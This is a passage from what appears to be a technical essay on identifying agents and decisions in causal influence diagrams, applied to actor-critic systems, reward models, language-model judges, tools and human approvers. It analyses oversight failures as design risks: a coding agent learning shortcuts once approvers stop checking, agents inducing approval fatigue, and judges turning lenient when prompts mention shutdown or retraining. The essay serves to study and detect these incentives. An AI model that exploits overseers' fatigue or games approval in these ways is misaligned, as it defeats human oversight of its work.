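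If the actor were a fixed line of code that selects the highest number, A would be a chance node. But the code would read Q in every run, so the diagram would need the arrow Q → A, and the false conclusion would not follow.

The two-agent diagram doesn't show the incentive even when the actor is marked correctly. The actor's path to its utility is A → Y and the critic's is still Q → Y → W, and neither passes through S or R. Kenton and colleagues point out that the instrumental control incentive applies to a single agent, and that a version for several agents would have to capture the actor and critic's joint influence. They don't supply one, but they recover the expected incentive from a coarser diagram that merges the pair into one agent.

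Roman Leventov prefers a single agent for a different reason. He modelled the one-step actor–critic algorithm from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, and concluded that the action is a decision while the critic's estimate is part of the mechanism behind it. In that algorithm, the critic estimates the value of a state, and the error in that estimate determines how the actor's policy changes. The actor can run without the critic after training, so Leventov's reading suits a system whose developers discard the critic before deployment. The two-agent reading is better for a system that consults its critic before every action, because the designer needs to know what influences the critic's estimates. Both readings mark A as a decision, so neither supports the false conclusion.

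### A critic that steers its actor

Conversely, marking the critic as a decision risks treating it as more strategic than it is. In an invented example, an actor chooses between two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.4. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 or 0.2 with equal probability, for an average of 0.6. The actor receives the critic's report before it acts and takes the action with the higher reported number, so the diagram includes the arrow Q → A.

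If the actor takes action a, the critic's expected squared error is

(Q(a) − E[R | a])² + Var(R | a).

The critic can remove the first term by reporting the average reward accurately. The second term is the variance of the reward, which depends on the action, not on the accuracy of the report.

With the accurate report (0.4, 0.6), the actor takes action 2. The reward is then always 0.4 above or below the estimate, so the expected squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. With the report (0.4, 0.3), the actor takes action 1, the reward is exactly 0.4 and the error is zero. The estimate for action 2 is wrong, but it doesn't add to the critic's error because the actor never takes that action. The average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

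A critic that maximised W in every way it could would therefore steer the actor towards predictable rewards, much as a recommender can gain by making its users more predictable. It would have an incentive to influence the state and the reward, but not to make the reward high.

In a version of the example without the arrow Q → A, each component adopts a best response to the other's rule, and both outcomes are equilibria. When the actor always takes action 1 and the critic reports (0.4, 0.3), neither can do better by changing only its own rule. To bring about the outcome it prefers, the critic would have to choose its rule by anticipating how the actor will adapt. Kenton and colleagues discuss a simpler game in which an agent can affect its own utility only in this way. Their assumptions rule out such strategies, so Algorithm 2 mislabels that agent's decision and utility as chance nodes. They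 leave open which agents learn to exert influence through their decision rules.

Ordinary critic training gives no reason to expect it. After the actor takes action a and receives reward r, a typical update is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where α is a small learning rate. The update takes the action as given, with no term for how a different report would have changed it. If the estimate for action 2 is 0.6, half the updates raise it by 0.4α and half lower it by the same amount, so on average it stays where it is. If the estimate is 0.3, the average update raises it by 0.3α. With α = 0.1, four tries of action 2 lift the estimate to just over 0.4 on average, which is enough for the actor to start preferring it.

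This correction depends on the actor sometimes trying action 2. If it never does, a low initial estimate stays low and the system settles on action 1 for lack of data, which looks just like steering. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can swap the variances but keep the averages, so that action 1 gives a reward of 0 or 0.8 with equal chance and action 2 always gives 0.6. A steering critic would raise its number for action 2 from 0.3 to 0.6, because action 2 is now the predictable one. An ordinary critic with enough data on both actions reports about 0.4 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2, both before and after the swap.

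Some training methods could still produce steering. One is to train the critic by reinforcement learning with W as its reward, crediting each report with everything that follows from it, including the actor's choice. Another is to train many actor–critic pairs and keep the one with the lowest prediction error, which favours pairs that have settled on predictable actions. These are inferences from how the updates and the selection work, and an experiment might show that the effect is too weak to matter.

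Both kinds of critic pass the adaptation test. An ordinary critic's estimates respond to the rewards because the estimates affect its error, and they would stop responding if the error no longer depended on them. "Decision, with utility W" is therefore the correct label for it. But the path criterion then admits an incentive over every variable on every path from Q to W, whereas ordinary training optimizes W only along Q → Y → W. A designer can check whether a critic also uses the route through A by choosing the actions at random, which removes only Q's influence on A. An ordinary critic's estimates won't change, while a steering critic's will become accurate because they can no longer influence the action.

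### Reward models and language-model judges

Many language models learn from a component that has a role like the critic's. A reward model is a network that developers train on human comparisons of answers to score new answers during reinforcement learning. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade answers. Let D be the answer and V the score or verdict. By analogy with the critic, the label for V depends on what can change the scoring rule Ṽ while the answering model is being trained.

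The score V from a **fixed scorer**, one whose scoring rule nothing changes, is not a decision. V is the answering model's utility, because that model's policy adapts to the rule. If a reward model gives longer answers slightly too much credit, training lengthens the answers, and no later step corrects the reward model. The human judgement that the score stands for is not a utility in this diagram, because the policy would not respond if the raters changed their minds.

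When developers retrain a scorer from time to time, its scoring rule responds to how people rate answers. The recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks is similar. If developers fitted its model of the user to past clicks, which Kenton and colleagues call common practice, a change in how recommendations alter users' opinions would change the clicks, then the fitted model, and then the recommender's policy. As with the crash log in the coding example, the game diagram doesn't show this chain.

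A reward model that developers refit every month could create the same chain. If reading confident answers makes raters trust confidence more, the next reward model will score confident answers higher, and training will then make the answers more confident. The refitted reward model is also a decision if the diagram includes its utility, agreement with the raters. But like an ordinary critic, it fits whatever answers it receives, so it has no incentive to change what the other model writes.

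A scorer that learns together with the model it judges can learn to steer that model if the scorer's reward depends on answers it has influenced. For example, a judge might comment on a draft, wait for the revision and then grade the revision as correct or incorrect. Developers reward the judge when its grade matches an answer key, and the reward reinforces the comments as well as the grade. If the judge grades short factual answers correctly 98% of the time and long arguments 80% of the time, it gets more reward from comments that turn arguments into short answers. Developers can prevent this by letting that reward reinforce only the grade and using a separate reward for comments that improve the answer.

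A judge may also respond to the consequences of its verdicts without any training, if its prompt states them. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to classify 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, varying only the system prompt. The prompt either gave no consequences or stated that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

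Gupta and colleagues report that the share of unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the stated consequence. A simple average of their detailed results for the same two safety datasets gives smaller falls, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, dataset, type of answer and stated consequence in those results, the share fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The largest fall was on subtly harmful answers, of which a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged 33.1% unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned wide deployment.

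They had predicted that the deployment prompt would make the judges stricter, but it made them more lenient. They suggest that training has left the models with a habit of avoiding conflict, and that the judges were not reasoning about consequences. Another possible explanation is that the judges favoured the model under evaluation. Such judges would be lenient under all three prompts, since a good grade also helps a model to reach deployment. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 written chains of reasoning under these prompts found no mention of the consequences, which fits either explanation.

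The experiment changed the stated consequences but never included a prompt in which the verdict had no effect on them. A further prompt could mention retraining in the same words and add that the verdicts in this batch will not count. The leniency should then disappear if it came from the verdict's expected effects, and remain if it came from the alarming language.

### A test for a language-model component

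The same cut works for any language-model component whose choices have effects that a prompt or an environment can change. For example, a model might send each customer complaint to team A or team B, and the designer suspects that it chooses the team to get the customer a quick reply. The model's weights stay fixed, but its rule for choosing a team may change with its context.

1. **Choose what to measure.** Here it is the share of complaints that go to team A. For free text, choose a feature such as whether the answer recommends a refund, and have somebody who doesn't know the condition label each output.
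2. **Change the consequences.** In one condition team A replies within a day and team B within a week, and in the other the speeds are reversed. The prompt can state this, or the model can handle a series of complaints and see how long each customer waited.
3. **Sample many outputs in each condition.** A single answer shows little, because the same prompt can produce different answers.
4. **Cut the output's effect and repeat both conditions.** Add that a clerk will reassign every complaint at random, whichever team the model picks. In the uncut conditions, include a sentence of similar length about a clerk who records each complaint and leaves it where it is.
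5. **Compare the two responses.** Subtract the change in output under the cut from the change without it.
6. **Repeat with different wording.** Rename the teams, reverse the order in which they appear and paraphrase the instructions.

The percentages below are invented. They show the share of complaints that each of two models sends to team A. The models look identical until the designer makes the cut.

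| Faster team | Does the model's choice take effect? | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| B | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| A | No | 55% | 88% |
| B | No | 50% | 23% |

Reversing the speeds shifts both models' choices by 70 points when the choices take effect. When the cut removes that effect, the first model's shift shrinks to 5 points, so about 65 points of its response depend on what its choice brings about. The second model still shifts by 65 points, picking whichever team the prompt describes as fast even when its choice makes no difference.

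The cut separates the two explanations because both conditions contain nearly the same words, including "fast". So the model should behave differently once the clerk reassigns everything only if it responds to consequences, rather than just to that word.

The result requires more data than a simple comparison because it combines four estimates. With n independent outputs per condition, its standard error is at most 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 100 outputs and 5 points for 400. Either sample size is ample for detecting a response of 65 points. To detect an effect of 3 points, close to the averages Gupta and colleagues report, a designer could need about 4,400 outputs per condition, although using the same complaints in every condition would reduce that number.

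A model that does respond to consequences can still fail this test. Under the cut, every choice is equally good, so the model may keep picking the fast team. Theorem 1 avoids the problem by assuming that agents always break ties the same way, which nobody can assume of a language model. Attaching a small drawback to the choice, such as a longer form for whichever team is faster, solves the problem. A model that pursues quick replies will fill in the form when its choice affects who handles the complaint and avoid it when the clerk will reassign the complaint anyway.

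If the model doesn't respond even without the cut, the designer can ask it in a separate run how long a customer will wait with each team. A correct answer makes it less likely that the model misunderstood, though a model can state a fact and still not use it when it acts.

### Tests of intention in GPT-4 and later models

*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives an early version of such a test, defining intention by what an agent does when an outcome is guaranteed. If Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, she will stop once they are certain to grow anyway. In the behavioural version of this definition, a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes the system's policy, and the outcome belongs to a smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee has this effect. An observer can apply this version without access to the system's goals or beliefs. The paper proves that it matches a definition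 based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

Guaranteeing an outcome cuts its dependence on what the system does. The paper applied this test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised chewing an aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, GPT-4 had, under the definition, intended to get the user medical help.

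Another test included a control for wording. GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. Its change in behaviour therefore depended on which word the user said, not just on the mention of a fruit.

The paper also describes a case where the method may give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The paper gives two other explanations: the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Under either explanation,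 the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. A better test would name C-4 in both prompts and vary only whether the user already knows how to make it.

These demonstrations used single conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would have answered the same way. Developers have also long since replaced that model. Later work with larger samples mostly uses simulated worlds, where an experimenter can change a consequence without relying on a sentence in the prompt.

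Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on reaching a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, leaving the key with no use, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. The model's tendency to pick up the key therefore depended mostly on what the key was for, so under the causal test the key is a means and not a utility.

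The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. In the version without a door, 75% of the model's unnecessary moves went towards the key, which suggests that the key itself also attracted it. A third grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. Doing so added no steps, so even a weak attraction could decide the route, whereas a detour usually outweighed it. This is the problem of ties that a small penalty solves.

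Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grid, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the length of the best route the same, and none had a statistically significant effect on performance. A designer can use such changes as a control in the test above. If a model reacts as strongly to a rotated map as to a changed consequence, its reactions are evidence only that its output is unstable.

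They warn that behaviour alone can mislead. A model that has the goal may fail because it lacks the ability, and a model with a different goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal for now. So they trained separate programs to read the model's internal activations. These programs recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A wrong move can therefore come from a wrong map, and the adaptation test would record it as a weak response to consequences.

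Researchers can also intervene inside the component. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes grid-world experiments that altered a model's written reasoning or its activations to test whether these affect its choice of action. The paper uses "belief" and "preference" only as names for measured behaviour and internal representations. Such interventions can help locate the part of the model that produces a response, but they can't replace the cut, because a piece of reasoning may control an action that doesn't depend on its own consequences.

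### Tools

Practitioners often count tools as part of an agent. For example, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model agent as a language model combined with software such as tools, communication protocols and memory. That definition is sensible for describing a product, but in a causal game diagram a tool needs its own node if the designer wants to know whether the tool's output rule can adapt.

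Other definitions would count many tools as agents. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, uses a textbook definition under which an agent is anything that maps what it perceives to actions and maximises expected utility, so image classifiers and smart sprinkler controllers both qualify. This suits Ceriscioli's aim of recovering causal knowledge from systems that perform well. But the definition is too broad for deciding which nodes to mark as decisions, because a classifier can perform well while its rule stays the same whatever people do with its output.

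A calculator is the simplest case. It returns 12 for 3 × 4 whether the result is used to pay a bill or never read, so its output is a deterministic chance node. It still belongs in the diagram if the model's decision affects the world through it. Leaving it out could hide that the model controls a payment by choosing what to enter into the calculator.

A search index with a fixed ranking formula is a chance node for the same reason, but it can look adaptive because its results change as people add documents. The designer should draw the documents as a separate node with an arrow to the results, so that new documents change only the formula's input. If the model can write to the index, the diagram also needs an arrow from the model's decision to the documents, since the model could influence its later search results.

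Such an index also shows why the test needs a cut. If a designer adds "these results will decide a patient's treatment" to a query, a ranking formula that matches words may return medical pages, so stating a consequence changes the output. If the designer then adds that the results will be thrown away, most of the medical pages remain, because the formula is only matching words.

A ranking that learns from use has a rule that responds to the people or models that use it. What it serves depends on how it learns:

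- One design predicts from past records which pages users will click, and sorts pages by the prediction. If an experimenter shows users a random order instead of the ranking's own, the rule still adapts to changes in what users click. It serves accurate prediction, like an ordinary critic.
- Another design tries different orders and keeps those that earn more clicks. When users see a random order whatever the ranking proposes, no order earns more than any other, so the rule stops adapting to what users click. The order of the results is then a decision with clicks as its utility.

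With the first design, the chain from users' habits to the next version of the ranking runs between mechanisms, so it appears only in the mechanised graph. With the second, a diagram that includes users' opinions admits an incentive to influence those opinions, as in the recommender example. The same two designs are possible when the user is a language-model agent, though "clicks" may then mean the pages the agent cites or the tasks it completes.

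A tool that accepts a query and returns a summary can look like a search index even when it calls a second language model, which may choose the sources, decide what to leave out and remember earlier requests. The designer should replace the single tool node with nodes for the second model's choices, and run the test on that model with its own prompt and memory. If the supplier gives no access to the model, the designer can state different uses for the summary in the query, then add the cut. If the summary changes with the stated use but stops changing under the cut, that is evidence of a decision inside the tool. If the summary doesn't change with the stated use even before the cut, that is weaker evidence that the tool makes no decision, since it may strip such statements from the query before the second model receives it.

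Testing each part separately doesn't show how the parts behave when connected. Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe. The actor and critic illustrate this, since neither has a path through the reward to its own utility, but the pair pursues the reward. The tool's label also applies only to the version the designer tested. If a supplier replaces the fixed formula behind an interface with a language model, the node changes from chance to decision even though the designer's own code stays the same.

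## Classifying users, overseers and other humans

Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions will have different consequences, and an experimenter can tell them about the change. Yet game diagrams often represent humans with chance nodes, such as the one for the user's opinions in the recommender diagram.

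Chance node is often the right label for a variable describing a person, because one person can appear in a diagram as several variables. People choose what to click, but they don't usually choose their opinions in order to bring something about. If reading about pandas makes a user fonder of pandas, the opinion has changed without serving any utility. The diagram can still show an AI system's incentive to influence the person, since a path from a decision to a utility can run through chance nodes.

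But a chance node can hide a person's strategic response. In an invented example, training rewards a coding agent with 2 points for thorough work, 3 for a shortcut that the human approver lets through, and 0 for one the approver catches. The approver reads half of all changes and catches every shortcut in them. Shortcuts therefore earn 1.5 points on average, less than the 2 for thorough work, so the agent learns to be thorough.

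Suppose the approver loses 1 point for reading a change and 10 for letting a shortcut through. Reading is worthwhile only if more than 10% of changes contain shortcuts, so once the agent is always thorough, the approver has no reason to read anything. If developers then train the agent again, a shortcut earns the full 3 points and the agent learns to take it. A designer who drew the approver as a chance node with a fixed 50% reading rate would have expected the agent to stay thorough indefinitely.

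Representing the approver as a chance node is harmless if the approver's rule stays the same over the period modelled. For example, the prediction of thorough work is correct for a training run that ends before the approver's habits change.

### The recommender and its model of the user

The diagram for the recommender designed to earn predicted clicks has five variables. H₁ is the user's original opinion, M is a model of that opinion, D is the content the recommender selects after observing M, H₂ is the user's opinion after seeing the content, and U is the number of clicks predicted from M and D. D has arrows to H₂ and U, but H₂ has no arrow to U, so Everitt and colleagues found no incentive to influence opinions. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it would deliver content that users want.

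Kenton and colleagues object that the diagram doesn't show where the predictions come from. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a forum post about this design, gives a numerical example of the problem. A recommender picks five posts, and the user sees each link only after clicking the previous one. Users click a link to a cat post 50% of the time. They click their first panda link only 40% of the time, but reading that post makes them click every later panda link.

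Five panda posts bring an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts bring just under 1. A recommender rewarded for actual clicks should therefore show pandas. One rewarded for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions should show cats, because the predicted click rate is 50% for cats and 40% for pandas.

Suppose developers fit the click predictor to a log of past sessions, some with only panda posts and some with only cat posts. In an average panda session, the user sees 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 links and clicks 2 of them. The click rate for panda links in the log is therefore 77%, and a recommender trained on this predictor will choose pandas. If reading about pandas had no effect on opinions, the rate would be 40% and the recommender would choose cats.

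In the mechanised graph, this dependence is the chain H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret this as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way. That seems right for forms of influence already in the log. A recommender trained once on a fixed log cannot learn new forms, but it could if it were repeatedly deployed and refitted.

The example also limits a claim in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which applies the same path criterion to media recommenders. The paper says the criterion shows either that an instrumental goal may be present or that it is categorically absent. But arrows between non-decision mechanisms make the second conclusion unreliable.

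#### Predictions that exclude influence

Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had a different procedure in mind, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes. The developers learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and score each recommendation as if those preferences had stayed the same. The score then doesn't depend on how recommendations change opinions, so the diagram has no arrow H̃₂ → Ũ. To get suitable data, Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would receive if users saw it on its own. In the panda example, that gives the 40% rate.

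Another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that, in practice, developers can't easily infer a user's original opinions from that user's past clicks. They can pool data from many users, but then original opinions are hard to separate from influenced ones. Showing each user only one post would separate them, but would provide much less training data.

Even with the right data, the recommender may change opinions as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Scoring recommendations as if preferences had not changed slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were random. The method removes the incentive to change preferences, but it makes the system safe only if unintended influence is harmless.

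Armstrong and Gorman illustrate a further problem with a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who owns an expensive sword. The match may make the player overvalue the sword, but it also teaches the player about the game. A designer who scores the match "as if the player's opinion of swords had not changed" must specify whether the player's new knowledge still counts. If the knowledge and the opinion change together, a system may learn to behave as if it were manipulating the opinion. One of the researchers behind the path criterion replied that a system may still influence a variable it has no incentive to control, and said they had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" to make this clearer.

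#### Leventov's redrawing

Leventov argues that the original diagram mixes two levels. In his view, M, the model of the user, is the mechanism of H₁, learned by observing the user over repeated recommendations. He therefore draws an arrow from H₁ to its own mechanism. If the developers use past clicks, he expects them to learn the user model and the click predictor together, so he connects these in both directions. If the click predictor is instead a fixed formula that converts the strength of a preference in the user model into a click rate, he removes all the arrows into Ũ.

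His fixed formula is a useful third possibility, but the redrawing seems unnecessary. The recommender reads M as an input, and a developer can change M for one user in one session, so M behaves like an object-level variable. The procedure that produces M from data is its mechanism, M̃. The fixed formula may also fail to remove the influence. If developers fit the user model to past clicks, and recommendations led some past users to like pandas, the model may overestimate how much similar new users like pandas. The chain would then run through M̃ instead of Ũ.

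In all three versions, the practical question is whether the next user model or click predictor would change if people began to respond differently to recommendations. The designer can answer it by reading the training plan and checking whether the data include clicks that followed earlier recommendations.

### A human who can override an action

The other disputed diagram concerns a person who can stop or replace an agent's action. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt describe such systems with a rule

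P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent has policy π. Kenton and colleagues draw the action the agent selects as D and the action carried out as X, with D → X → S, where S is the next state. The override rule is part of X̃, the mechanism of X.

X̃ describes what the supervisor tends to do over many runs, so an arrow X̃ → D̃ means that the agent's decision rule adapts to the supervisor's habits. It does not mean that the agent sees each override before acting. If the supervisor warned the agent before it acted, the warning would need its own node with an information edge to D.

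For example, suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a fast route and 6 for a slow one. The supervisor sometimes stops it from taking the fast route, and it then earns nothing. If the supervisor does this 30% of the time, the fast route earns 7 on average, so the robot should choose it. At 50%, the average falls to 5, so the robot should choose the slow route.

Whether the arrow exists depends on how the robot learns. Langlois and Everitt prove that a method which searches for the policy with the highest actual reward takes the overrides into account. Evolution strategies work this way, by trying out variations of a policy and keeping what works. But Langlois and Everitt also prove that the solution to the equations behind Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, doesn't depend on the override rule. Q-learning credits each reward to the action carried out, so the robot learns that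 the fast route is worth 10 when the robot actually takes it, and keeps choosing that route however often the supervisor stops it.

Kenton and colleagues draw the arrow X̃ → D̃ because they assume agents respond optimally to the actual overrides. The designer should leave this arrow out for a robot trained by Q-learning. D is still a decision, because the robot would learn a different rule if the rewards for the two routes changed.

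If a supervisor follows a standing instruction, their override rule can remain part of X̃. If they would become stricter after learning that accidents do more harm, the designer should treat them as an agent and draw the override as a separate decision whose utility is preventing accidents. Some supervisors also inspect the agent's policy, for instance by examining a neural network's internal activations. The override rule then responds to the agent's decision rule, so the mechanised graph needs the arrow D̃ → X̃.

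### Raters, approvers and end users

A human's output can be a decision for the human and also determine an AI system's utility. Since a node has only one label, the designer should draw two nodes, such as a rater's score and the model's resulting reward. The human's underlying preference is a third variable. In an assistance game, where a robot tries to serve a preference that only the human knows, that preference is a chance node with an arrow to the utility.

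The table gives the evidence for each label and the failure a designer may miss by leaving the label out. "Source of a utility" means an AI system's reward copies or predicts the human's output.

| Human output | Label | Evidence that decides it | Failure that a wrong choice hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's score | Chance | Raters score a repeated set of answers the same way, whatever they learn about the use of the scores | The designer relies on raters to correct harmful effects that they will not respond to |
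| Rater's score | Decision | Raters change their scores when they learn what the scores will affect, but not if the scores will be discarded | Raters adjust their scores to get a result they want |
| Rater's score | Source of a utility | Training on different scores would produce a different policy | The model learns to impress raters instead of doing the task well |
| Approver's verdict | Chance | Approvers catch the same share of planted errors at low and high stakes | The approval step gives less protection than the designer expects |
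| Approver's verdict | Decision | Approvers check more carefully when they learn that errors have become more common or more costly | Approvers relax as the agent improves, and the agent later exploits this |
| Approver's verdict | Source of a utility | The agent's training rewards approval | The agent learns to make bad actions look routine |
| End user's clicks | Chance | Users click the same way whatever they learn about how the system uses clicks | The designer expects users to resist unwanted influence, but they don't |
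| End user's clicks | Decision | Users click differently when clicks shape later recommendations, but not when the system ignores clicks | Users click on things they don't like in order to steer the system |
| End user's clicks | Source of a utility | Different click data would produce a different policy | The system learns to change users so that they click more |

### How human approvers behave

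Recent studies suggest that an approver's rule often changes, but not always in response to consequences. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over a similar period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

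Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The two explanations support different labels. A reviewer who reads less because errors have become rarer is adapting to the consequences of approval, as a decision-maker would, whereas one who approves out of habit has a changing rule that doesn't serve a utility in the diagram. To distinguish them, an experimenter could tell reviewers that a new version of the agent makes more mistakes and see whether they read more carefully. Telling another group that a second reviewer will make the final decision anyway would cut the link between their approval and its consequences.

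Experiments with payments come closer to this test. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), monetary stakes made participants rely less on an AI's advice and answer more accurately. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), two bonus schemes also reduced reliance on AI. Some participants solved tasks themselves even when they agreed with the AI, purely to collect the bonus. Their choice was therefore a decision, but the utility was partly the payment, which a diagram with accuracy as the only utility would leave out.

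*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of human raters, found that an accuracy bonus had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Raters working without AI assistance were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one. They may have tried harder but been unable to do better, so this result doesn't show that their ratings are chance nodes. An experimenter should also measure effort, for example by recording which evidence people open.

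These payments are also very different from the stakes for a busy employee, who may bear little of the harm from a bad approval. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

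Users don't always approve each action individually. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. The human decision is then the earlier choice of that setting, and each later approval is a chance node that always has the value "yes". In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, often because it showed a command without its effects. In that case, the designer should draw an information edge to the approval from the command's text but not from its effects.

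*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to make individual approvals and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also describes planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they can take effect. These measures show whether approval works as a check, but not whether approvers respond to stakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise, which is closer to the adaptation test.

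The same paper proposes checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. If the agent's decision rule responds in this way to how approvers behave when tired, the mechanised graph needs an arrow to that rule from the approver's mechanism. The agent may also be able to cause the fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness of confirmation prompts, and that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to induce it. A designer can show this risk by adding a node for the number of approval requests, with one arrow from the agent's decision to the new node and another from the new node to the approver's verdict. If the agent's utility depends on approval, the diagram then admits an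 incentive to overload the approver.

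## Deciding which components form one agent, and finding agents that no node shows

After using the tests to identify the decisions, the designer still has to work out which of them belong to the same agent. This grouping affects the predictions drawn from the diagram, because one agent coordinates all its decisions, while two agents can each do their best and still interfere with each other.

Suppose two language-model components each choose a file format, A or B. Both get 1 if they both choose A, 0.6 if they both choose B and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would pick A twice. With two agents, B and B is also a Nash equilibrium, because either would drop from 0.6 to 0 by switching alone. A designer who draws the two components as one agent will miss the risk that they settle on B. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls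 this miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal.

### How Algorithm 2 groups the nodes

Game diagrams use colour to show which agent owns a node. Algorithm 2 gives one colour to each group of decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, regardless of the edges' direction. For example, when a human can override an agent's actions at two time steps, the same utility has terminal edges to both of the agent's decision rules, so both decisions get the same colour. The actor and the critic get different colours because no terminal edge connects the actor or its utility to the critic or its utility.

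A connection can run through several nodes. Suppose a writing model adapts to an accuracy score and a length score, while a formatting model adapts only to the length score. Terminal edges connect both models to the length score, so all four nodes get the same colour. The diagram then shows a single agent that pursues accuracy and brevity, although the formatting model would not respond to a change in the accuracy score.

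Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group (Assumption 1), so they assign unconnected groups to different agents. Their reason is that an agent with two unconnected groups of decisions could reason about each separately, and no experiment could show whether one agent or two were deciding. A language model that answers emails for one score and plays chess for another would therefore count as two agents, even though it uses the same weights for both. This is harmless for analysing incentives as long as neither task affects the other's score, but it can hide the fact that retraining the model on chess may also change how it answers emails.

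### Two agents with one goal

Algorithm 2 makes the opposite mistake in an assistance game. The human knows their preference, θ, but the robot sees only the human's actions. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect their shared utility. Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph for this game. But the shared utility has a terminal edge to every decision rule, so Algorithm 2 merges the human and the robot into one agent.

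The merged diagram hides the main difficulty of the game, that the robot may misread the human. In a small version, a person wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and taps the table once or twice (H). The robot hears the taps and brings a drink (R). Both get 1 if it is the right drink. If either of them reversed the code, the other should too, so their decision rules have arrows to each other. A single agent that remembered which drink it wanted would not need a code.

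Kenton and colleagues suggest that loops like this could help to repair the grouping. They mention a condition called sufficient recall, from 2008 work by Brian Milch and Daphne Koller, which holds if the arrows among each agent's own decision rules never form a loop. The merged agent fails this condition, so the designer should split it into the person and the robot. Each then has only one decision rule, so neither contains a loop.

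The s-reachability test shows where the loop comes from. The robot hears the taps but doesn't know θ, so the path Ĥ → H ← θ → U is open and the person's rule matters to the robot. If the robot also knew θ, that path would close and the loop would disappear. The repaired algorithm would then still merge the person and the robot, even though they are physically separate and controlled by different processes. The condition distinguishes agents by what they know, which isn't always the distinction a designer wants.

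The repair also doesn't determine which grouping should replace one it rejects. In the game with four decisions, treating every decision as a separate agent would also remove the loops, so the algorithm would need a further rule, such as preferring the fewest agents. Another weakness is that the repair would split some systems that most people would regard as one agent. For example, if a language model loses part of its context between two decisions, the later decision may depend on information that only the earlier one had, as the robot's does.

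No later paper appears to have published a corrected grouping step, although obscure work may exist. A system's designer can often do without one by recording, for each decision, which weights or person produce it, what information is available when it is made, and who can change its decision rule. This information, which Algorithm 2 does not use, is usually enough to tell whether two decisions with a shared utility have the same owner.

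### A decision that the test misses

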